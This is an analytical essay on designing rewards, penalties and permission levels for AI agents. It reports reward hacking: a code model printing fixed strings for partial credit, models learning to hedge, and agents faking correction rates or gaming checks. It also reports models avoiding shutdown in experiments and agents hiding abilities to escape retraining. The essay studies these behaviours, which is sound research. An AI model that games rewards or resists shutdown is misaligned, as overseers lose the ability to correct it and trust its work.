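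The researchers tested four reward models on prompts with several acceptable answers, using a tolerance of 10 per cent of the normalised scores. They also tried a median cut, which gives the upper half of the responses one reward and the lower half another. Each cell shows discriminative ability, then specificity.

| Reward model | Raw score | Clustered | Median cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2%, 42.4% | 97.4%, 52.5% | 67.6%, 60.4% |
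| Skywork V2 | 98.1%, 45.2% | 96.0%, 50.4% | 67.3%, 60.1% |
| GRM | 97.0%, 41.4% | 82.6%, 78.5% | 66.5%, 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3%, 35.4% | 85.4%, 56.0% | 65.7%, 58.7% |

A step helps only if it falls in roughly the right place. Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every model, but the median cut lowered it for every model because the cut loses about a third of the ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

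The gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain, because an appendix gives its clustered specificity as 43.6 per cent under the default settings, barely above the raw figure. Clustering also did worse on a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every good response outscored every bad one. GRM's share fell from 83.3 to 35.3 per cent, because a single tie between a good and a bad response counts as a failure.

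### Whether clustering improves training

Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw to test whether ties protect a model in training. In most of the training examples, the preferred response was the one that followed the instructions. In the remaining 10 or 20 per cent, the two responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". They then trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model.

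With 20 per cent hedging examples, training on the raw score improved correctness at first, then reduced it as the model hedged more and more. That model's answer to a riddle filled up with the word "possibly", while the model trained on clustered rewards ended up giving a plain answer. With 10 per cent, training on the raw score still reduced correctness somewhat. Clipping the most extreme rewards worked well at 10 per cent but failed badly at 20. Clustering helps here because a preference for hedging mostly separates the scores of equally correct responses.

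A broader experiment used the four existing reward models, two strengths of penalty for moving away from the original model, and three tests of mathematics and instruction-following, giving 24 comparisons with three runs per method in each. In ten of these, clustering did better by more than one standard deviation. The researchers count the other fourteen as showing no significant difference. The table shows average scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the untrained model scored 47.2 per cent.

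| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

The large gains on this test came from preventing damage. With ArmoRM, clustering avoided most of the collapse, but the model still ended up worse at mathematics than before training. Clustering added little where the raw score already worked, as with Skywork V1.

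The claim of no significant losses also depends on how the researchers treat failed runs. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one clustered run failed. That failure raised the standard deviation to 28.3, so the loss does not count as significant. The researchers explain that the model had answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the test question, which also happened in runs on raw scores. The explanation is reasonable, but a method that fails in one run of three could still be a problem for a developer who can train only once. The researchers tested one base model with one algorithm, GRPO. Clustering increased the running time by 15 per cent.

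In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit from rounding while training a chatbot for emotional conversation. One of their reward models estimated the probability that a reply was better than a reference reply, much like the S-shaped reward in the previous section. It identified the preferred reply 98 per cent of the time on a test set. But when used in training, it led the chatbot to write longer and longer replies until they reached the maximum length, because the preferred replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer.

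The researchers compared using the probability itself as a reward with a binary version that gave a reward only if the reply counted as better than the reference. The binary reward delayed the drift towards long replies, though they show this only in training curves and give no figure for the delay. Once a reply counts as better, making it even longer earns nothing more. But a reply that wins by being long still earns the full binary reward, so rounding could not have solved the problem.

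### Partial credit that is easy to earn

Even a perfectly accurate score can reward the wrong thing. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares common graded rewards by how easily a model can game them.

| Task | Graded reward | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object in an image | Overlap between the model's box and the correct one | Little opportunity, since overlap is nearly the goal itself |
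| Solving a mathematics problem | Closeness to the answer, or credit for steps | Reach a nearby number by wrong reasoning |
| Answering questions from search results | Word overlap with the correct answer | Include the right words without answering |
| Writing code | Share of tests passed | Pass weak tests, or fit the code to the tests |

The usual measure of word overlap is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. If the correct answer is "12 March 1978" and the model writes "12 March 1987", two of the three words match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 0.67 and earns two-thirds of the reward. In one of Verma's own runs, a search agent's F1 reward held at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

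Partial credit for code can fail in the same way. *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write code in many programming languages, reports an experiment in training a 4-billion-parameter model to write Lua. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong output. During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full credit. The model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0", regardless of the problem.

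A program that only prints "0" can earn more than a serious attempt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious attempt passes 5 per cent of the time, runs but gives a wrong output 55 per cent of the time, and crashes otherwise. It earns 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. Under the staged reward in *SecureCodeRL*, which gives 0.2 for valid syntax and 0.6 for any output, the serious attempt earns about 0.46 on average and printing "0" earns 0.6. Under both rewards, serious attempts should earn more once they pass often enough, but the model may stop making them before then.

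The models in the Lua experiment scored lower than a comparison model, and the gap was much larger on problems like those in training. The comparison is not entirely clean because, according to the appendix, the better-scoring model was the team's Fortran model. The printed strings are more direct evidence of gaming than the scores are.

Several coding projects reward only complete success. According to Together AI, DeepSWE, an agent that repairs existing software, earns a reward only if the project's whole test suite passes. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*, DeepCoder follows the same rule and uses the 15 hardest tests when a problem has many. Using the hardest tests matters because, under a binary reward, a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests earns the full reward.

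*RefineRL* (2026) proposes a compromise, setting the reward to the square of the share of tests passed before the first failure. With ten tests, passing only the first five earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, and passing the last one adds 0.19 instead of 0.10. A program that fails the first test earns nothing, even if it would pass the other nine. Squaring does not always restore the original goal. In the previous section's example, a cautious program always passes eight tests and an ambitious one passes all ten half the time. The cautious program would earn 0.64 if its eight passes came first, still more than the ambitious program's 0.5. Higher powers bring the curve closer to a step, and the fourth power would reduce the cautious program's reward to 0.41.

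A designer can also keep a graded reward but give it only for correct answers. Verma describes models that earn full marks for formatting while getting every answer wrong, and recommends multiplying the formatting reward by correctness instead of adding the two. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to judge empathy this way, multiplying a score for the quality of its reasoning by 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Performance on held-out data declined when they removed the reasoning score and rewarded only the verdict, so the graded score was useful when it could not make up for a wrong verdict.

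With binary rewards, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so Verma recommends them mainly for tasks on which the model already succeeds some of the time. He also suggests testing any reward on hand-written good, bad and nearly correct answers before training. In the Lua experiment, a program that prints "0" would have been a useful test case.

### Contract theory's arguments for steps

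The economist James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that a principal can sometimes motivate an agent very cheaply by severely penalizing very bad outcomes. Suppose output is the agent's effort plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, and each extra point of effort costs the agent 1 unit. The principal pays a fixed wage and imposes a penalty only when output falls below a cutoff. The penalty must be large enough that the last point of effort reduces the expected penalty by 1 unit.

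| Cutoff, in points below expected output | Penalty needed | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 15.9% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 185 | 2.3% | 4.2 |
| 30 | 2,256 | 0.13% | 3.0 |
| 40 | About 74,700 | 0.003% | 2.4 |

The principal has to raise the wage to compensate the agent for the expected penalty, so a lower cutoff is cheaper. A low cutoff works because very bad outcomes are strong evidence of low effort. Reducing its effort by 10 points makes an agent about 3 times as likely to fall below the highest cutoff in the table and 43 times as likely to fall below the lowest.

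This argument depends heavily on the shape of the noise. If a server failure ruins one run in a thousand regardless of effort, the penalty of 2,256 adds about 2.3 units of expected loss and the penalty of 74,700 adds about 75, without motivating any more effort. The argument also requires that the principal be able to impose penalties of any size.

The argument is still harder to apply to a learning algorithm such as GRPO. A planner might respond to an enormous, rare penalty, but with the cutoff at 30 points, only about 1 per cent of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain a penalty at all. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a single penalised attempt in a group would get an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty was 41 or 2,256.

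Jonathan Levin's 2003 work on relational contracts gives a different reason to use steps. These contracts are agreements that no court can enforce, such as a promised bonus for good work. The principal keeps the promise only if the future relationship is worth more than the bonus, which limits how much pay can vary with performance. Levin found that when the agent is indifferent to risk and its effort is hidden, the best pay scheme within this limit has a single step. Output that suggests high effort earns the largest credible bonus, and any other output earns the smallest payment.

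With the earlier bonus of 80, a step rewards extra effort near the threshold more than a ramp does. Suppose the noise again has a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold or the middle of the ramp lies at the agent's expected output. An extra point of effort then adds 3.2 to the expected bonus under the step, 1.9 under a 40-point ramp and 1.3 under a 60-point ramp. If the agent needs a gain of more than 2 to justify that extra point, only the step makes it worthwhile.

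The same reasoning could apply to AI agents when the designer can offer only so much, since no agent can be promoted beyond full autonomy. But the agent in Levin's model cannot fake its output. If faking a point costs 1.5, the step makes faking as profitable as honest work, while the 60-point ramp does not. So whether a strong incentive near a threshold is useful depends on how hard the measure is to fake.

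### Prohibitions without a price

A graded penalty lets an agent offset a violation with enough reward from other work. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each task and loses 5 for copying customer records to an outside server. If copying the records lets it complete eight more tasks, it gains 3. This is sensible if the designer would accept the trade. If no number of completed tasks could justify the leak, any finite penalty is a mistake, because a large enough workload will outweigh it.

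A fixed prohibition removes the trade-off. The most reliable form makes the action impossible, for example by giving the agent no access to outside servers. Where that is impractical, the designer can cancel the whole reward for any run that contains a violation, but this deters violations only if they are likely enough to be detected. An agent that would earn 10 honestly and 18 with the leak still gains on average from leaking if the chance of detection is below 44 per cent.

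A prohibition should follow a clear line in behaviour. "Send no customer records outside the company" leaves little room for argument, whereas an agent told to "send no more than 100" may send exactly 100. If the line has to run through a grey area, the designer can place it well on the safe side, where crossing it by accident does little harm.

Noisy detection weakens the case for an automatic penalty. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a violation, and a detector catches every violation but also flags one harmless run in 1,000. Among 100,000 runs, it will flag about 10 violations and 100 harmless runs. Cancelling the reward in every flagged run would mostly punish harmless behaviour, and training would push the model away from whatever triggers the detector. Blocking the action avoids this problem because it doesn't require judging each run afterwards.

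### Drawing the threshold at random

A designer can keep a pass-or-fail rule and still give the agent the incentives of a ramp by drawing the threshold at random. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b*, a score of *m* in that range earns a bonus *B* with probability (m − a)/(b − a). The expected reward is

B × (m − a)/(b − a),

which is a ramp from *a* to *b*. The same kind of averaging turned a set of strict abstention rules into the Brier penalty in the previous section.

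If the bonus is 80 and gaming the score costs 1.5 per point, the range must be wider than 53.3 points, as with an ordinary ramp. A 60-point range, from 20 to 80, is therefore wide enough, but a 40-point range, from 40 to 80, is not.

The agent must not be able to learn the threshold before it acts. Suppose the designer draws one threshold and keeps it for many runs. An agent that scores 50 and gets no bonus can infer that the threshold lies between 50 and 80. Each further point is now worth 2.67 on average, which makes gaming worthwhile again. With a range of 60 points, ruling out as few as 7 makes gaming worthwhile. The designer therefore must draw a new threshold for each decision and keep it where the agent cannot read it.

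Random thresholds could also correct a weakness of ordinary ramps under GRPO. When seven attempts score 79 and one scores 80, dividing by the standard deviation produces a full-sized update, even though the ramp spreads the reward over 60 points. If all eight attempts instead share one random threshold between 20 and 80, it falls between 79 and 80 in only one group in 60. In the other 59, all eight attempts earn the bonus and produce no update, so the average push towards the last point is a sixtieth as large.

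All the attempts in a group should face the same threshold. If the threshold were drawn separately for each attempt, eight identical attempts scoring 50 would each have an even chance of the bonus, and training would favour the ones that happened to get it. These results follow from the formulas, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the extra randomness slows learning too much.

Random thresholds are harder to defend for permissions and release decisions. Two agents with the same record could receive different permissions, and a dangerous model could pass because its threshold happened to be low. The designer can limit this by setting a minimum score that every candidate must meet and randomising only above it.

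### Choosing which differences to reward

The evidence supports grading only the differences that the measure can detect and the designer values, and treating the rest as ties. A gap of 0.001 between two reward-model scores should count as a tie, because scoring the same responses again could reverse it. A wrong date with the right day and month should score the same as any other wrong date, because the partial match can be detected reliably but is worth nothing to the user. Overlap between boxes in an image is both detectable and valuable, so a slope suits it.

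A designer can apply the first test by scoring the same work several times. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a difference of less than twice that, about 5.7 points, could easily be noise. For the second test, the designer can ask whether they would pay more for the higher-scoring result. If a program that passes eight tests out of ten is as useless as one that passes seven, the extra pass should not count towards the final goal, though rewarding it may still help a learner early in training.

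Clustering responses by treating small differences as ties leaves some arbitrary boundaries. Suppose differences of less than 10 points count as ties, and three responses score 0, 6 and 12. The middle response ties with both of the others, but they do not tie with each other, so any division into clusters separates two responses that ought to tie. In training, these boundaries do limited harm if they move from batch to batch, as they do in the clustering method, because the model has no fixed score to aim for. An agent's permission level needs fixed boundaries, and separate thresholds for promotion and demotion can keep noise from moving the agent back and forth between levels.

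## Penalties and the loss of everything at shutdown

Cancelling the whole reward for any run that contains a violation gives an agent a strong reason to avoid the first violation. After that, the agent has no reward left to lose, so the rule doesn't deter a second violation or a worse one.

### The price of going further

Economists call the added penalty for a worse act *marginal deterrence*. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published 1970) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars, and so might as well take 5,000.

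Suppose a minor violation gains an agent 10, a major one gains it 40, and the designer has a 50% chance of detecting either. The table shows the agent's average net gain under three penalty schedules.

| Penalty for minor, major | Net gain from minor | Net gain from major |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | −20 | +10 |
| 30, 100 | −5 | −10 |
| 100, 100 | −40 | −10 |

A flat penalty of 60 deters the minor violation but not the major one, while penalties of 30 for the minor and 100 for the major deter both. A flat penalty of 100 also deters both, but only for an agent that has done nothing wrong yet. Suppose an agent has already committed the minor violation by accident, and the same inspection would reveal everything it did in the run. Its expected loss is already 50, and committing the major violation as well would gain it another 40 without adding to the penalty.

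The graded schedule can fail here too. If only the worst violation sets the penalty, going further raises the expected penalty from 15 to 50. The agent still benefits, because it gains 40 and its expected penalty rises by only 35. Adding the two penalties together solves the problem, because going further then adds 50, which exceeds the gain.

The designer cannot add penalties if the total it can take away is limited to 100. The penalty for the minor violation must then be below 20 to deter the next step but above 20 to deter the minor violation itself, so the designer has to give up one of these aims. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, reach a related conclusion from a fuller model in which people choose how harmful an act to commit. They find that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very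 minor acts should be legal.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, as Stigler points out. If the designer wrongly penalises 20 per cent of harmless runs by 30, an honest agent expects to lose 6. Committing the minor violation raises the expected loss to 15, an increase of 9, which is less than the 10 the agent gains from the violation.

A designer can also raise the chance of detection instead of the penalty. A flat penalty of 100, with a 15 per cent chance of detecting the minor violation and a 50 per cent chance for the major one, gives the same expected penalties as the graded schedule. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) finds that graded penalties help when all acts are equally likely to be caught, but that equal penalties are best if the authorities can direct their effort at particular acts.

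### Evidence from three-strikes sentencing

California's three-strikes law of 1994 came close to a flat penalty. A third strike meant at least 25 years to life for any felony, violent or not, while a second strike doubled the usual sentence. Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, estimated the law's effects by using the order of people's convictions. Strikes began to accumulate only after a conviction for a triggering offence, and the list of these included burglary but not theft. Someone convicted of both therefore faced a second strike for the next felony if the theft came first, and a third if the burglary came first.

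Iyengar compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, and measured how the difference between them changed after the law took effect. Her data covered people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999.

| Change after the law | Facing a second strike | Facing a third strike |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending within two years | −9 points | −14 points |
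| Chance that a new crime was violent | +4 points | About +9 points |
| Chance that a reoffender did so outside California | +6 points | +8.5 points |

The falls in reoffending were 18 and 28 per cent. Iyengar gives the rise in violence among people facing a third strike as 8, 9 and 10 percentage points in different places. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of the new crimes, and burglary and theft a smaller one. Murder did not follow this pattern. Iyengar notes that premeditated murder still carried an added punishment because it could bring the death penalty.

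The higher share of violent crime does not prove that anyone switched to it, because the law may have deterred burglars more than robbers, leaving a more violent group among those who still offended. Iyengar finds some evidence of switching, such as a rise in rapes charged together with burglary or theft, but she cannot fully separate the two explanations. She estimates that the law prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year and added about 21,000, so violent crime still fell overall. The study is a working paper without peer review, and earlier findings about the law's effects conflict. Marvell and Moody (2000), for example, found little change in total crime but more murders.

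These numbers cannot be used to predict what an AI system would do. The offenders were people who feared prison and could learn about a heavily publicised law, whereas a model in training encounters a penalty only when one of its own attempts incurs it. The arithmetic of marginal deterrence still applies to any agent that weighs penalties against gains. The move to other states also suggests testing whether stricter penalties in one environment lead an agent to commit the same violations where monitoring is weaker.

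### When ending the episode pays

In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one attempt at a task, and whatever ends it also ends all further rewards and penalties. Designers often subtract a little from the reward at each step to encourage speed. Suppose a simulated car loses 1 point per step and 10 points if it crashes. If the car is 20 steps from its destination, it loses 20 points by driving there, so it scores better by crashing immediately, as it would anywhere more than 10 steps away.

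A reward of 50 for arriving would fix this, because driving on would then be worth 30. Raising the crash penalty above the total penalty for the longest possible journey would also work. The opposite mistake is to reward the agent for every step. If the reward is 1 per step and 5 for finishing, an agent with 20 steps left does better by wandering until time runs out.

Discounting can make the car drive on even without a reward for arriving, because a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the total penalty for the 20 remaining steps to 8.8. But discounting also makes a success worth less the more turns it takes, which *ProCredit* (2026) describes as a length tax on language-model agents. It reports that discounting led models to take fewer turns, and that accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard tasks.

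*FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a coding agent, applies its length penalty only to runs that finish and solve the task. A successful run of *n* tokens earns 1 up to an allowance of *N* tokens and 1 − α ln(n/N) beyond it. With α at 0.2, a run of twice the allowance would earn 0.86. Failed runs are not penalized for length, so an agent that expects to fail has no reason to give up early. The schedule still has one cliff, because a run that solves the task but hits a budget limit earns only 0.5.

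### Checking which risks a reward accepts

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a check for this kind of mistake that requires no training. They took published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving well until crashing halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the crash the higher total.

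To test the other two, they looked for the *indifference point*, the level of risk at which a reward function values driving and staying parked equally. If *p* is the chance of arriving safely, this is the value of *p* for which

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where *G* is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose staying parked earns 0, arriving earns 100, and crashing halfway earns 50 for progress minus a penalty of 150. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.5, so this reward function approves of any car that crashes on fewer than half its trips. On a 10-kilometre route, that is one crash every 15 kilometres. To demand at least 10,000 safe trips per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 150 to about a million.

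The designer then asks whether a person would accept that risk. Knox and colleagues used accident statistics as a rough guide and found that none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of those drivers. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The estimate for drunk teenagers is approximate, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

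One objection to a heavy crash penalty is that it may teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can avoid this without lowering the final penalty, either by starting with a car that already drives reasonably well or by starting with a light penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

The same check works for other agents. If an office agent earns 1 for completing a task, 0 for declining it and −20 for deleting a customer's files, its indifference point is one deletion in 21 tasks, a rate few customers would accept.

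### Shutdown as a fall to zero

An agent's *continuation value* is what it expects to gain in future if it keeps its present position. Permanent shutdown reduces it to 0. If an agent's continuation value is 100 and some action would lower the chance of shutdown from 50 to 30 per cent, that action is worth 20 to the agent, which should take it if doing so means giving up less than 20. If shutdown is certain whatever the agent does, its continuation value is already 0 and no threatened penalty can deter it, whereas demotion would leave it with something to lose.

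Retraining and replacement can have the same effect as shutdown on an agent that cares about its present aims, because its successor may pursue different ones. Such an agent may also have a reason to hide abilities that would lead to retraining.

All this assumes that the agent values what it could achieve by continuing to run. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from running to what it expects from being shut down. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could do harm. An agent that respects human wishes would also care whether it had defied a request.

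Experiments have not settled whether current models treat shutdown as a loss. Thorstad discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

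Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that resistance disappeared in the three models they examined once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the models were told that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. A model protecting its continuation value should have resisted more after hearing that, so confusion about which instruction took priority explains the result better.

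### Training agents to be neutral about how long they run

Thornley's proposal changes the agent's preferences and leaves the consequences of shutdown as they are. The agent should have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that this, together with other conditions, makes an agent neutral about shutdown, meaning that it never gives anything up to make a longer or shorter run more likely.

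Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called DReST to train such agents. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, and in round *i* a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here *n* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a run of the current length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* keeps long runs from earning more reward just because they contain more coins. The power of λ discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in seven of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh round, DReST multiplies the reward for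 another long run by 0.81 and the reward for a short one by 1.23.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks and language models. In unfamiliar grids, agents trained with DReST collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the coins available for the run length they chose than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The language models chose between descriptions of runs that differed in length and score.

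The newest version of *Towards shutdownable agents* also tests whether the models would give up some of their score to delay shutdown, a choice they had not been trained on. Suppose a short run scores 10, a long one scores 100, and each is equally likely. By giving up 2 points, the model can raise the chance of the long run to 80 per cent. Its average score rises from 55 to 80, but it scores 2 points less whichever run it gets, so a neutral model would refuse.

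| Result | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5%, 48.7% | 78.9%, 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0%, 29.7% | 41.8%, 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4%, 0.6% | 53.0%, 0.0% |

Training roughly halved the models' willingness to give up score to influence when they were shut down, though full neutrality would have reduced it to zero. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. All these models chose from options in a written scenario, which is very different from being an agent with real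 access to its own off switch.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality wastes useful work. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. This loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Both agents still get a perfect score for usefulness in these experiments, because the score compares an agent only with the best it could do in the run length it chose.

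Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, but the team has not yet tested this. The objection is strongest when the agent decides how long it runs. If its operators decide, a neutral agent loses nothing by leaving the decision to them.

A neutral agent might also create other agents that do resist shutdown. One reply in the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that the preference structure alone does not rule this out. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to create other agents secretly, so people would probably notice.

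### Keeping the weights of retired models

A developer can also make retirement less final. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the learned numbers that define a model, so a developer that keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences.

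Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the downsides of retiring models, which include losses for users who value them, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company usually shuts old models down entirely but made an exception for Opus 3, partly because it was popular, and made no similar commitment for future models. Keeping every model available would be too expensive, since the cost is roughly proportional to the number of models.

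Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but points out that it depends on the company's survival. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

Storing an agent's weights reduces the cliff at shutdown only if the agent cares about running again. If its continuation value is 100 and it sees a 10 per cent chance that someone will restart it with the same prospects, retirement still cuts that value to 10 at most. Storage also does little for an agent that wants its present aims pursued now, because it can't act on them while it is stored.

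The promise to preserve a model's weights is not evidence that preservation changes how models behave. A developer could check by running the same shutdown test three times, telling the model in one run that its weights will be kept, in another that they will be deleted, and in the third nothing about them. The instructions for complying would have to be equally clear each time, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results show how easily unclear instructions can produce behavior that looks like a wish to survive.

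## Permission levels that an agent can gain and lose

An agent that has been demoted still has something to lose, unlike one that is certain to be shut down. A permission ladder, a series of levels that each allow more freedom than the one below, lets an organisation reward and penalise an agent in smaller amounts. But every boundary between levels is a potential incentive cliff. The designer has to decide how many levels to have, how far apart to put them, and what should move an agent up or down.

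### How a ladder works

Weber and Taneja assign each of an agent's skills one of four permission levels, so an agent might send routine replies alone while a person still approves its contracts.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch people work, without producing anything | Guides the agent |
| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
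| Draft | Prepare outputs for use | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the task alone | Steps in for exceptions |

Above the sandbox, promotion requires a human's approval and the low, falling correction rate described in the first section. If the organisation has a reliable automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also pass it. The system lowers the level without human approval when the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when the agent's work becomes too different from what it has handled before. To get the level back, the skill must qualify again and a human must reauthorise it.

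Requiring the correction rate to have fallen excludes an agent that has never needed a correction, because its rate cannot drop below zero. It also lets an agent qualify by making a few deliberate mistakes at the start. The designer could fix this by waiving the rule for agents whose correction rate is already well below the ceiling.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sorts permissions by type of action instead. The five levels allow an agent, in order, to read files; write drafts; send messages; run code and use paid services; and spend money, sign documents or delete things. An agent needs a reputation score of at least 0.7 and no incidents to send messages, and a score of 0.8 to run code. At the top level, a person still approves each action. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, justify such caution on the grounds that a financial trade or a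 deleted database is harder to undo than a draft email is to discard. Su adds that the software that carries out the agent's tool calls must enforce the level, because stating it in the prompt does not bind the agent.

### Separate thresholds for promotion and demotion

A correction rate is a noisy measure. In the first section's example, an agent qualifies with at most two corrections in 50 reviewed outputs, or 4 per cent. The table shows how often agents of different quality would pass.

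| True correction rate | Passes one review | Passes three reviews in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 78% |
| 4% | 68% | 31% |
| 8% | 23% | 1.2% |

Requiring three passes in a row keeps out nearly all the agents that need twice as many corrections as the ceiling allows, but it also delays many good agents.

If failing a single review also caused demotion, an agent with a true correction rate of 4 per cent would change level at about 44 per cent of reviews by chance. The designer can prevent this with hysteresis, setting different thresholds for moving up and moving down. If demotion requires at least six corrections out of 50, the same agent, once promoted, loses its level at only about 1.4 per cent of reviews.

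The gap between the thresholds makes the system slower to detect real decline. An agent whose true rate rises to 8 per cent after promotion would keep its level for about five reviews on average, or about 240 outputs. An agent that knows both thresholds could also deliberately lower its standards after promotion, as long as it stays safely below six corrections.

### Why repeated tests can favour honest work

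In a single test, honest work is the better choice only if earning a point honestly takes less effort than faking it. A ladder of permission levels tests an agent repeatedly, so skill it learned honestly also helps on the next test. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) model this difference in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*. An agent passes a test by raising its true skill, by gaming the test, or both. It keeps a fraction ρ of its true skill until the next test, but it has to fake any gamed points again.

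If a point takes effort *h* to earn honestly and *c* to fake, and the agent discounts the future by β, honest effort is possible only if

h × (1 − βρ) < c.

Suppose *h* is 5, *c* is 1, and both β and ρ are 0.9. An agent that earns a point honestly today still has 0.9 of it at the next test, which saves 4.5 units of effort then, or 4.05 after discounting. The honest point therefore takes a net 0.95 units of effort, slightly less than the 1 unit that gaming takes. If there were only one test, the same agent would game it.

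This condition is necessary for honesty but does not guarantee it. If the agent is too impatient or forgets too quickly, no arrangement of thresholds can make it work honestly. If the condition holds, whether the agent works honestly depends on where the designer puts the thresholds.

For AI agents, the weakest assumption is that past gaming doesn't help the agent later. An agent that finds a way to fool an automatic checker may save the trick in its memory and use it again. If the agent retains tricks as well as it retains skills, the long-run cost of gaming in the example falls from 1 to 0.19, and the agent is much better off gaming. The designer would have to change the tests often enough that old tricks stop working.

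### How far apart to put the levels

In the model, promotion can improve an agent's skill, because higher levels bring better opportunities to learn. Huang and colleagues call this the leg-up effect. The effect makes very low thresholds easy to exploit.

To continue the example, suppose the agent earns 4 units per period at the upper of two levels, for a discounted total of 40. The agent starts with no skill. The table shows the total discounted effort needed to reach the upper level and stay there.

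| Threshold | Skill gained from the level each period | Honest effort | Gaming effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
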